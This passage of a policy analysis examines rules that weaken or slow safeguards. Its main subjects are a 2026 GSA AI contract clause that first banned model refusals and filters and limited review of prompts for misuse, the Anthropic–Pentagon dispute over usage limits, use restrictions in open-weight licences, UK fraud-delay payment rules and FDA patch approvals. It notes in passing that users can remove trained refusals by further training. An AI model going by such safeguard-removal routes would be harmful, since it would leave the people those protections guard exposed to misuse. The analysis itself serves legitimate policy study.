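| Refusals trained into the model | Vendor could keep them |
| Standing instructions that tell the model to refuse | Vendor had to remove them, since this leaves the weights alone |
| Classifier that blocks lawful requests the vendor dislikes | Vendor had to switch it off |
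| Classifier that blocks illegal requests | Vendor could keep it, since the licence covered only lawful purposes |
| Usage policy | Clause overrode it |
| Suspending an official who breaks the usage policy | Vendor could not do it |
| Suspending an account that a thief is using | Vendor could do it, since a thief is not an authorised user |

The draft protected trained refusals less than the table suggests. The ban applied to the whole system, including the model, so a trained refusal still counted as a refusal. The draft only excused the vendor from having to correct it. If the vendor later trained a stricter version, an agency could have argued that the stricter training was a discretionary policy in another form.

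Some safeguards are hard to classify. When Claude Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, for instance, the user still gets an output. The draft seemed to anticipate such designs, because it required systems to show which model had handled a request and why. A vendor could have argued that the weaker model's answer satisfied the rule, and an agency could have replied that it had paid for the stronger model.

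The draft would also have encouraged vendors to move safeguards into the weights, where they are harder to adjust. A vendor can relax an external filter for one customer in an afternoon, but changing a trained refusal requires more training. Government customers need such adjustments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Anthropic case describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. A disease agency may well have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem, without any contractual ban on refusals.

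The draft would have put resellers in a worse position than developers, because it made the company that signed the contract responsible for its suppliers' compliance. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI through a standard online agreement that it cannot negotiate, but it would have had to promise that the AI provider followed every part of the clause.

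The draft allowed the agency and the vendor to revise the paragraphs on licences and data in an individual order, so an agency that wanted the filters could have kept them. But each agency would have had to know that it was losing the filters and ask to keep them.

### Monitoring with "eyes off"

The same draft limited who could look at government data, which it defined to include prompts, answers, logs and metadata. Vendors had to follow "eyes off" procedures that let their staff read this data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Vendors also had to log and justify each access and make the log visible to the government.

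The "eyes off" rule applied to human reviewers, so it did not forbid software that scans prompts for misuse. However, another paragraph let vendors use government data only to perform the contract, to provide support, or for purposes the contracting officer had approved in writing. A vendor could reasonably have argued that automated scanning is part of providing a safe service. But the vendor could not have used the results to train a better classifier, because the draft prohibited using government data to improve AI models.

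Suppose the software flags a benefits agency account whose user keeps asking about one woman's address and daily movements. The user may be a fraud investigator, an employee stalking a former partner, or a criminal with a stolen password. The last two cases would count as incidents, because the draft uses a federal security law's definition, which covers violations of law as well as break-ins. But the vendor's reviewer may have to read the conversation to tell whether there is an incident. A cautious vendor would send the alert to the agency and let it investigate.

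That would work against a thief or a rogue employee, though not if the agency's leadership had ordered the misuse. But government prompts can reveal police investigations and military plans, and any outsider who can read them could leak them. Anthropic had already accepted tighter limits in Claude Gov, its model for national security customers. According to the district court, a monitor in Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

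### From the June draft to the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June after heavy criticism from industry. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The government would be allowed to use a system only for the purposes defined in the contract or order, and would be entitled only to features that were commercially available and needed for the work. A vendor that sells a filtered model to the public could therefore supply the same filtered model to an agency. The draft kept the limits on human access to government data.

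The June draft was stricter on political neutrality. It required vendors to "ensure" that their systems were truthful and free of ideological manipulation, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. Pullin and colleagues warned that the change mattered for vendors with built-in content moderation, who could no longer excuse a breach by pointing to normal commercial practice. For example, an agency might have treated a refusal to write about a controversial movement as ideological bias.

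GSA issued the final version of the clause around 1 October, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which let the agency apply it before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and mentions no return of the broad licence or the ban on refusals, so the narrower June approach to use rights probably survives. The clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency can therefore disregard a usage policy that contradicts the clause, but a vendor's ordinary filters no longer seem to contradict it.

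As in March, a vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same applies to changes that degrade performance, which might include a new filter that blocks useful answers. This should not slow urgent fixes, since the vendor may give notice afterwards. The government may also suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed its performance problems.

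The final clause softened the neutrality rule to "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who does not know exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, thinks the clause leaves officials a little room to "force the hand of a vendor" but is much less open to political abuse than the earlier versions. That seems right, because an official who dislikes a refusal can still press the vendor but can no longer cite a general duty to answer.

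### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that preceded the GSA draft concerned the usage policy for Claude Gov, a model that the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used since March 2025. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Department used the model, so the safeguard depended on the Department keeping its promise.

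In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". According to the California court's order, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

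Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Department then made two formal designations, one under section 3252, which dates from 2010, and the other under a broader procurement security law from 2018 (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

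In California, the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and the court found no evidence of such a risk. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the Department tests each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also cited an email from 4 March, a day after the designation, in which the Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei "we are very close here". It concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Department could still choose another vendor.

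The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result under the 2018 law. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), read the law to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but noted that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Department could not keep using old versions forever.

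The two courts agreed more than their results suggest, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252. They differed more sharply on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Evidence supports both explanations. The Department began demanding "any lawful use" months before the public dispute, and it demanded this of every vendor. But Hegseth and Trump did far more than decline to sign a contract, and they attacked the company's politics in their statements.

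The majority's reading matters for safeguards beyond this case because training a model to refuse a request also shapes a product so that it denies a function. On this reading, the Department could treat an ordinary safeguard as a security risk whenever it disapproved of it, even without a contract clause. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In her view, the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

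On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, but civilian agencies are buying Claude again. On 27 October, GSA announced a 40 percent discount for these agencies (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

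### Elected officials or vendors

The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because a commander facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company's approval. An army that buys from dozens of suppliers would also struggle to plan if each attached its own conditions.

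Anthropic gave separate reasons for its two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an analyst could once read only a few people's public posts and purchase records, but a model can combine such records for millions of people.

The reliability argument is stronger, because the developer knows a lot about how its model fails and the Department can check the claim by testing. The two sides could have agreed to lift the restriction once a model passed a particular test. The surveillance argument depends more on political values, and in a democracy it is mainly for legislators to decide how much surveillance to allow. Under an "any lawful use" term, however, where the law is old or vague, the executive's own lawyers decide first what is lawful,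 often in secret, and a court may never review their answer.

Neither argument required the government to punish Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that the Department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch. The Department could then have set its own rules, and Anthropic would not have had to support a use it thought dangerous. Switching works only while some capable vendor accepts the government's terms. If every leading developer refused the same use, the government would have to do without it or try to compel one of them, as Hegseth had threatened.

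### Open-source licences

Developers who release a model's weights have fewer safeguards available. Anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot filter requests or suspend accounts, and users can remove trained refusals with further training. A licence that prohibits certain uses is one of the few protections left. A company with a reputation and assets to lose will probably obey the licence, although an extortion gang will not.

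A licence that prohibits particular uses is not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, bars licences from restricting the use of a program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The Free Software Foundation likewise counts the freedom to run a program for any purpose among its essential freedoms.

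Without this rule, a hospital would have to check the licence of every component in the software it uses, because one author might ban animal testing and another might ban work for the army. A typical program combines components by hundreds of authors. Vague moral terms are also hard to interpret. The software developer Douglas Crockford once released code on the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". Companies' lawyers could not say what the condition meant, and the Free Software Foundation classified the licence as non-free.

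The Definition is a private standard, so a developer can choose a restrictive licence and give up the label. Meta released its Llama models with a list of prohibited uses but still called them open source. The standard becomes something like a blocking rule when a law or a large customer rewards developers for meeting it. The final GSA clause is a mild example. According to Wiley's alert, the clause does not require vendors to pass its rules on foreign control down to suppliers of open-source components, and it defines these components as openly licensed for any party to use, study, modify and redistribute. A component whose licence bans military use might not qualify for this exemption.

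The EU's AI Act offers a larger reward for open licensing. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to regulators and downstream developers, but exempts models released under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. If developers lost the exemption by banning dangerous uses, they would have a reason to drop the ban.

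The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose models reduce that risk. They rule out the exemption for licences that allow only non-commercial or research use, forbid redistribution, or impose special terms on companies with many users. But they appear to allow narrow safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. On that reading, a licence that forbids using a model to develop biological weapons would keep the exemption, even though it would fail the Open Source Definition. A licence that bans all military use is less likely to keep it, since the ban would also cover field hospitals and mine clearance. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a cautious developer might still prefer a licence without restrictions.

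Losing the EU AI Act's open-source exemption has modest consequences. The developer has to write more documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there, but it can keep its restrictions on use. Even with the exemption, open-source developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so their developers gain nothing under Article 53 by removing safety terms from their licences.

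## Payment rules that fix the deadline or the method

Banks, like telephone companies, have limited freedom to refuse customers' requests. Payment law also sets how quickly they must make payments and, for many online payments, how they must verify the payer's identity. These rules are meant to ensure that rent arrives on time and that a stolen password isn't enough to empty an account, but fraudsters also know the rules and can plan around them.

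The rules are poorly suited to authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into authorising the payment. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) cites over 230,000 British cases in 2023, with losses of £459.7 million. About 98 percent of this fraud went through Faster Payments, a system that moves money between British accounts almost instantly.

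### The duty to pay

In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to supposedly safe accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The couple went to a Barclays branch twice to order the transfers. Each time, the bank phoned Mrs Philipp before paying, and she confirmed the transfer. She later sued the bank, arguing that a bank must not carry out an order when it has reasonable grounds to believe someone is defrauding the customer.

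In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It held that a bank must pay promptly if the account holds enough money and the instruction is clear, even if the payment seems unwise. Earlier cases had required banks to hold back when a customer's agent, such as a company director, seemed to be stealing from the customer. The court distinguished those cases because an agent has no authority to defraud the customer, so the orders were not the customer's, whereas Mrs Philipp had given the order herself. The judges left it to regulators, the government and Parliament to decide who should bear such losses, but let her pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money.

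The duty applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a bank can include in its terms a right to refuse suspicious payments. Without such a term, refusing a valid order is a breach of contract. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* similarly prevent a bank from refusing an order that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless paying would be unlawful.

Until October 2024, the Regulations also generally required a bank to get the money to the recipient's bank, or refuse the order, by the end of the next business day. A bank that suspected fraud but had little evidence therefore had about a day to decide whether to send money it might never recover or refuse an order when it might be unable to justify doing so. Refusing did not necessarily protect the victim either. Firms told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks' treatment of customers, that a customer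 who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank.

### How long 72 hours lasts

Since an amendment took effect on 30 October 2024, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* have allowed the customer's bank to delay a payment if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The bank must establish those grounds by the old deadline, the end of the next business day. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others, such as the police or the recipient's bank, in order to decide whether to pay.

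By the same deadline, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do, unless doing so would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest and charges that the delay causes, even if it eventually refuses the payment. For example, if the delay leaves a customer's credit card bill unpaid for three days, the bank owes the late fee, but it does not owe the profit on shares that a customer could not buy in time.

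Suppose that at 10 a.m. on a Monday, a retired teacher orders her bank to pay £20,000 to an investment firm that does not exist. The bank's business days run from Monday to Friday and end at 5 p.m.

| Time | Hours since the order | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | 0 | Bank receives the order | Bank receives the order |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | 1 | Software flags the payment; the teacher does not answer her phone | The same |
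| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | 31 | Bank must have paid or refused | Bank must have reasonable grounds and have notified the teacher; it may then keep holding the money |
| Wednesday, noon | 50 | If the bank paid, the money has probably gone | Recipient's bank reports other complaints about the account; the teacher cancels |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | 103 | – | Last moment to pay or refuse |

The new deadline is 103 − 31 = 72 hours later than the old one. The Treasury's memorandum also gives this figure, but the Regulations do not mention hours. They let the delay run to the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order, which is three business days later than the old deadline. Weekends and public holidays do not count. If the teacher had ordered the payment at 10 a.m. on a Thursday, the old deadline would have been Friday at 5 p.m. and the new one the following Wednesday at 5 p.m., which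 is 120 hours later.

The bank must not routinely use all of this time. In its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the FCA expects the bank to pay as soon as its enquiries show that it should. If the bank finds nothing further by the last day, it still has to decide, and the delay gives it no new right to refuse. In *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, the barristers Evans and Patel (2024) also pointed out that the draft did not make clear what the bank should do when a customer does not reply. The customer may be busy, may have read the warning and dismissed it, or may be under the swindler's influence.

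The extra days mainly help the sending bank, because the recipient's bank must make the funds available immediately, which according to Freshfields normally means within two hours. The FCA accepts a longer wait when releasing the money would break the law on money laundering or terrorist financing, or when circumstances outside the bank's control prevent it from finding out whether it would.

The power covers only payments in sterling within the United Kingdom, so it would not have helped Mrs Philipp. It also doesn't apply when the bank suspects its own customer of the fraud, although the money-laundering rules may then stop the payment.

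### The cost of a wrong guess

Delaying an honest payment can do real damage, for instance if a family is waiting to finish buying a house. The conditions are meant to keep such cases rare. The FCA interprets "reasonable grounds" as more than speculation but less than knowledge, with some objective basis in fact, and warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. According to the Treasury, a bank cannot use the power to delay whole categories of payments, such as all transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

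Evans and Patel expected this test to cause problems. If a court later finds that a bank's grounds were not reasonable, the bank has acted outside the new power, and it may owe the customer more than interest and charges. A bank that uses artificial intelligence to judge payments may also struggle to explain why it suspected a payment. A trader whose customers' payments all stop might also try to sue, though the barristers thought such a claim would be very difficult.

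For payments by consumers, the finances nevertheless favour delay, because of a separate rule that took effect on 7 October 2024, three weeks before the delay power. Banks must now reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. Suppose the teacher's bank sees a 10 percent chance that her £20,000 payment is a scam. If it pays at once, its expected share of the reimbursement is

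0.1 × (£20,000 ÷ 2) = £1,000.

Holding an honest payment might cost the bank £50 in late fees. The reimbursement rule does not cover large companies' payments, so the bank expects to lose nothing by sending them at once, and even a £50 fee is a reason not to delay them. Larger customers can also agree with their bank to give up the delay mechanism, and Evans and Patel suspected that some banks would encourage them to do so.

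### Did the delays reduce fraud?

Nobody has published a count of how often banks use the power. Before it took effect, the government's impact assessment estimated that 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments might trigger a fraud alert, or 0.04 to 0.24 percent of the total. A spreadsheet error had put the estimate at 16 million to 27 million in an earlier version, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The committee, which reviews such assessments, rated the plan for monitoring the policy as weak.

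In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many times banks had used the power to delay payments in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted. Blake (2026), in *Payments*, answered for the Treasury that it does not collect such data and that the FCA is the responsible regulator. The FCA had planned to gather figures from firms informally before proposing a permanent system. It also told banks to record the reasons for each delay, its length and whether they eventually made the payment, so some of this data should exist.

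Researchers have studied the reimbursement rule much more closely. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced it, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared scams sent over Faster Payments after October 2024 with those sent between April and December 2023. The monthly value of these scams was about 21 percent lower in the later period, equivalent to a drop of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The share of losses reimbursed to victims rose from 54 to 65 percent.

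Payment Expert (2026) reports figures from the banks' trade association, UK Finance, that seem to contradict this. Losses to authorised push payment fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million. Much of the difference arises because Frontier Economics assigned each scam to the day the victim paid, while UK Finance counted claims when banks closed them. Victims of investment scams may take an average of up to 18 months to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concern payments from before the new rules. UK Finance also includes business and international payments.

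Frontier Economics' method is better for judging a policy that began on a particular date, but UK Finance pointed out a weakness. To compare the two periods fairly, the researchers counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Romance and investment scams often surface later, so the best available figures are least informative about them. The delay power should help most with these scams, which the Treasury cited when it argued that banks needed more time to "break the spell".

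The evaluation did not try to measure the effect of the delay legislation, which Frontier Economics' presentation of the results, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), lists as out of scope. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes, because they came three weeks apart and applied to the whole market.

The pattern of the decline suggests that reimbursement mattered more than the longer delay. Scam payments began to fall before October 2024, at a time when banks knew they would have to reimburse victims but could not yet use the longer delay. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. Reimbursement gave receiving firms a new reason to close scammers' accounts, whereas the delay power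 did not apply to incoming payments.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period often have lower ones in the next, regardless of the law. Sending banks may also have delayed payments to the firms with the highest rates. One firm said reimbursement was the main reason for its new investment programme, but the programme also included software for holding and releasing risky payments. The two rules probably work better together, because having to reimburse victims gives banks a reason to investigate payments, and being allowed to delay payments gives them time to do it.

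Some of the fraud also moved elsewhere. Losses on international payments, which neither rule covers, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics could not determine how much of that increase the policy caused.

### Deadlines for machines

The EU has moved towards shorter deadlines. Its 2024 regulation on instant payments requires instant transfers in euros to reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. That leaves time for software to score a payment for fraud risk, but not for staff to telephone the customer. The sender's bank must therefore do more checks beforehand. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer approves the transfer.

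The same regulation replaced one safeguard with another. Banks used to compare the names on each payment with lists of people under EU sanctions. False matches on common names caused many rejected payments, which would have been unworkable under a ten-second deadline. Banks must now check all their customers against the EU's lists at least once a day, and may not repeat this check while an instant payment is under way. A daily check works about as well for sanctions, because the lists change far less often than people make payments. It would be a poor substitute for fraud checks, because the payment itself is often what looks suspicious.

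An AI provider can face a similar problem if its contract promises an answer within two seconds, or the return of a suspended account within one business day. A classifier can meet the two-second deadline, but an analyst who has to compare weeks of prompts from several accounts may well need more than a business day. The British solution would be fairly easy to adopt here. The contract could allow a longer suspension on stated grounds, with notice to the customer and compensation for direct costs.

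The comparison is weaker for ordinary requests, because an AI provider can often answer a doubtful question, keep investigating and close the account later, while a bank that releases a payment may lose its only chance to stop the theft. But a single answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, could do serious harm, and the provider cannot recall it, just as a bank cannot recall cash that a thief has withdrawn.

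### Two factors and what counts as one

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, prescribes how banks check a customer's identity. It requires strong customer authentication when someone accesses a payment account online or orders an electronic payment. The customer must supply at least two of three things: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone that receives a code; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The elements must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not weaken the other. The detailed rules began to apply in September 2019, but regulators gave online card payments more time. The extension ran until the end of 2020 in the EU and until March 2022 in Britain, which kept the rule after leaving the EU.

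The definition leaves out much of what a bank knows about a customer. In a 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank regulators, accepted that a customer's typing rhythm or the angle at which they hold their phone can count as something the customer "is", because these come from the customer's body. Shopping habits do not count, so if a man buys the same groceries every Friday evening from the same phone at the same address, the pattern is good evidence that he is the one paying but cannot replace his fingerprint or his code.

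The rule allows providers to use such evidence. The detailed standards require them to monitor payments for signs of fraud, such as an unusual amount or malicious software on the customer's device. They also let a provider skip the two factors for some low-risk payments if its overall fraud rate is low enough. For online card payments, the rate must not exceed 0.13 percent for payments of up to €100, 0.06 percent for up to €250, and 0.01 percent for up to €500. Providers can meet these limits by any method that keeps fraud low, which makes the two-factor requirement less restrictive.

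Two-factor authentication seems to have worked against the fraud it was designed for. The EBA and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card payments that used it had lower fraud rates than those that didn't. Fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party to a card payment was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Part of that gap may have other causes, such as the greater risk of buying from a distant, unfamiliar shop.

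With bank transfers, however, a swindler can get the customer to complete both steps. The teacher in the earlier example would enter her password and approve the payment with her fingerprint, and the bank would correctly conclude that she was paying. The EBA and the European Central Bank found in 2025 that customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, mostly because of scams of this kind. In Britain, according to Payment Expert, losses to unauthorised fraud, chiefly on cards, fell by 5 percent in 2025 to £703.4 million, while losses to push payment fraud, in which customers are tricked into sending money, rose. One year's figures cannot show that criminals switched from unauthorised fraud to push payment fraud, but they do show that a lot of fraud now passes a correct identity check.

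The technique is still useful because without it, thieves could go back to using stolen passwords. But a bank that spends its budget on a third proof of identity does nothing for a genuine customer who has been deceived. Checking for suspicious patterns in the payments or having a trained employee talk to the customer is more useful in that case.

The EU is revising the rule in a new Payment Services Regulation. The Commission's 2023 proposal would let the two elements come from the same category, as long as they stay independent, so a face scan and a fingerprint could be enough. It would also require banks to monitor location, time, device and spending habits as a check separate from the two elements. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. Under that agreement, providers without adequate fraud prevention would have to cover their customers' losses,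 which would give them a reason to go beyond the prescribed method. The 2015 Directive's rule applies until the new regulation takes effect.

Britain is reviewing its own rules on strong customer authentication and how regulation can support AI agents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026). A rule that requires proof that a person is present may need rethinking once people ask software to shop for them, because the person may not be present when the software pays.

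The FCA avoided fixing a method in its guidance on delayed payments. Its draft had listed types of fraud and risk factors for banks to look for. Most firms that commented on the list objected that it left out important frauds and would soon be out of date, though others wanted to keep it to protect against needless delays. The FCA dropped the list and instead told banks to weigh the circumstances of each payment and keep up with new intelligence. AI regulators must also choose whether to prescribe a method. If they name a particular filter for dangerous prompts, they could make it a minimum, as payment law does with its two authentication factors, which at least leaves providers free to add something better.

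### When a bank may shut out an app

Under the 2015 Directive, banks must also let licensed budgeting apps read a customer's transactions and licensed payment apps order transfers, if the customer agrees. A bank may refuse an app access only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced" reasons relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that app. Britain has the same rule.

The law does not list the evidence a bank needs to refuse an app access. Records showing that the app had accessed the accounts of people who never signed up for it would be strong evidence, but a general belief that new apps are risky would not be enough. The bank must tell the customer that it has refused access and why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break the law. It must also report the incident to the regulator immediately, with the details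 and its reasons, and restore access when those reasons no longer apply.

This covers only a small part of the fraud that involves such apps. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that, according to banks, most of it comes from deceiving customers, for example through investment scams or fake refunds. If the teacher sends her £20,000 through an honest payment app, the bank cannot block the app, because the app has done nothing wrong. The bank can delay the payment, but the FCA expects it to treat an order from an app like any other unless it has objective, documented reasons not to.

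App companies worry that banks will use the delay power against them. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry*, John Burns, a former regulator who now advises payment firms, replied that sending money to an account at a financial technology firm is not by itself a reasonable ground for suspicion. He added that a bank that regularly delayed payments on that ground would attract the regulator's attention. The regulator would need figures to notice the pattern, which is another reason to publish how often banks delay payments and how many of those payments turn out to be legitimate.

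Delays also cause problems for honest apps. A shop may assume that a delayed payment has failed and cancel the order, then receive the money days later. App companies asked the FCA to make banks notify them of delays, but banks replied that this would take up scarce time and might alert suspects. The FCA did not require banks to notify the apps.

The payment rules have an advantage over the EU's rules for rival assistants on Android phones, under which Google helps to decide which competitors are safe. In payments, a public regulator licenses the apps, and banks must report every refusal to it. A bank can still act quickly against an app that is stealing, but it has to justify its decision to a regulator that competes with neither company.

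### Fraud data between banks

The teacher's bank would find the scam sooner if the recipient's bank told it that the account is two weeks old, has received money from nine strangers and has sent all of it abroad within minutes. British firms have often said that data protection law stops them from sharing such information, although the Information Commissioner said in 2024 that the law permits it.

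The Information Commissioner is right about the law. Fraud prevention is a recognised reason for using personal data without consent, and the recipient's bank could answer the question above without revealing anyone's salary or medical bills. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this simpler, because a company using data to prevent crime no longer has to weigh its interest against the individual's. The sharing must still be necessary, which protects people whom a bank wrongly suspects of moving money for criminals. A warning shared among all the banks could leave an innocent person without an account.

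Even when the law allows banks to share data about a payment, they may have no system for doing so. When the FCA consulted on delayed payments in 2024, some firms supported sharing but objected that they had neither a legal framework nor a technical platform for exchanging the details when a customer places a payment order. The FCA referred them to the Information Commissioner's guidance. It also weakened its own text from saying that banks "should share" information about delayed payments to only encouraging them to, which may make it easier for a bank to decline.

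Later evidence suggests that the law was never the only obstacle. Firms still reported difficulties in sharing data in real time when Frontier Economics evaluated the rules between September 2025 and June 2026, well after the Information Commissioner's statement. They gave three main reasons, none of which was data protection law. A sharing system is of little use until most firms have joined it, small firms may pay more to join than they expect to gain, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. More guidance on privacy would not solve any of these problems, but a requirement to join a common system might, particularly if large banks, which send and receive most of the payments, paid most of the cost.

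## Approval, notice and explanation procedures that slow protection

Some rules set a procedure that a company must complete when it wants to protect people, such as getting an approval, giving notice or explaining its reasons. Approval rules can make it harder for a company to fix a flaw in its product. A regulator or laboratory usually tests and certifies one version of a product. If the maker then fixes a flaw, the repaired version is untested and may need a new certificate before anyone can sell or use it, while the flawed version remains certified.

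### Security patches for medical devices

Makers of infusion pumps, heart monitors and similar medical devices need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Many of these devices run on ordinary operating systems that need frequent security patches, and some people mistakenly believed that the FDA had to approve each patch. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS 2017* (2017) reports that an FDA official was still listing this belief as a myth at a conference that year. Security advice from Indiana University describes the same myth among people who run such systems, who expected "onerous changes requiring FDA approval and paperwork".

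The FDA says in a fact sheet that manufacturers can always update a device for cybersecurity, and that it typically does not need to review changes that only strengthen security. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA told MedTech Intelligence that there are exceptions. For instance, a patch that makes nurses enter a password before changing a dose could delay treatment in an emergency, so the FDA may reasonably want to review it first.

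The FDA had already given much the same answer in guidance in 2005, so the belief persisted for at least twelve years after the FDA corrected it. Some manufacturers may have been genuinely unsure, because they had to judge for themselves whether a patch was significant, and the FDA could act against them if they judged wrongly. But testing a patch on every model is expensive, and a manufacturer that blamed the FDA could put off paying for it. In December 2022 Congress required makers of new internet-connected devices to have a plan for supplying patches.

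### Approving changes in advance

A security patch normally doesn't change a device's medical function, but retraining an AI device can change every result it gives. The FDA handles such changes through a predetermined change control plan, which it approves together with the device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

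The maker writes the plan before the device goes on sale. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. After that, the maker can introduce each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The maker must still meet labelling and quality-control duties, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

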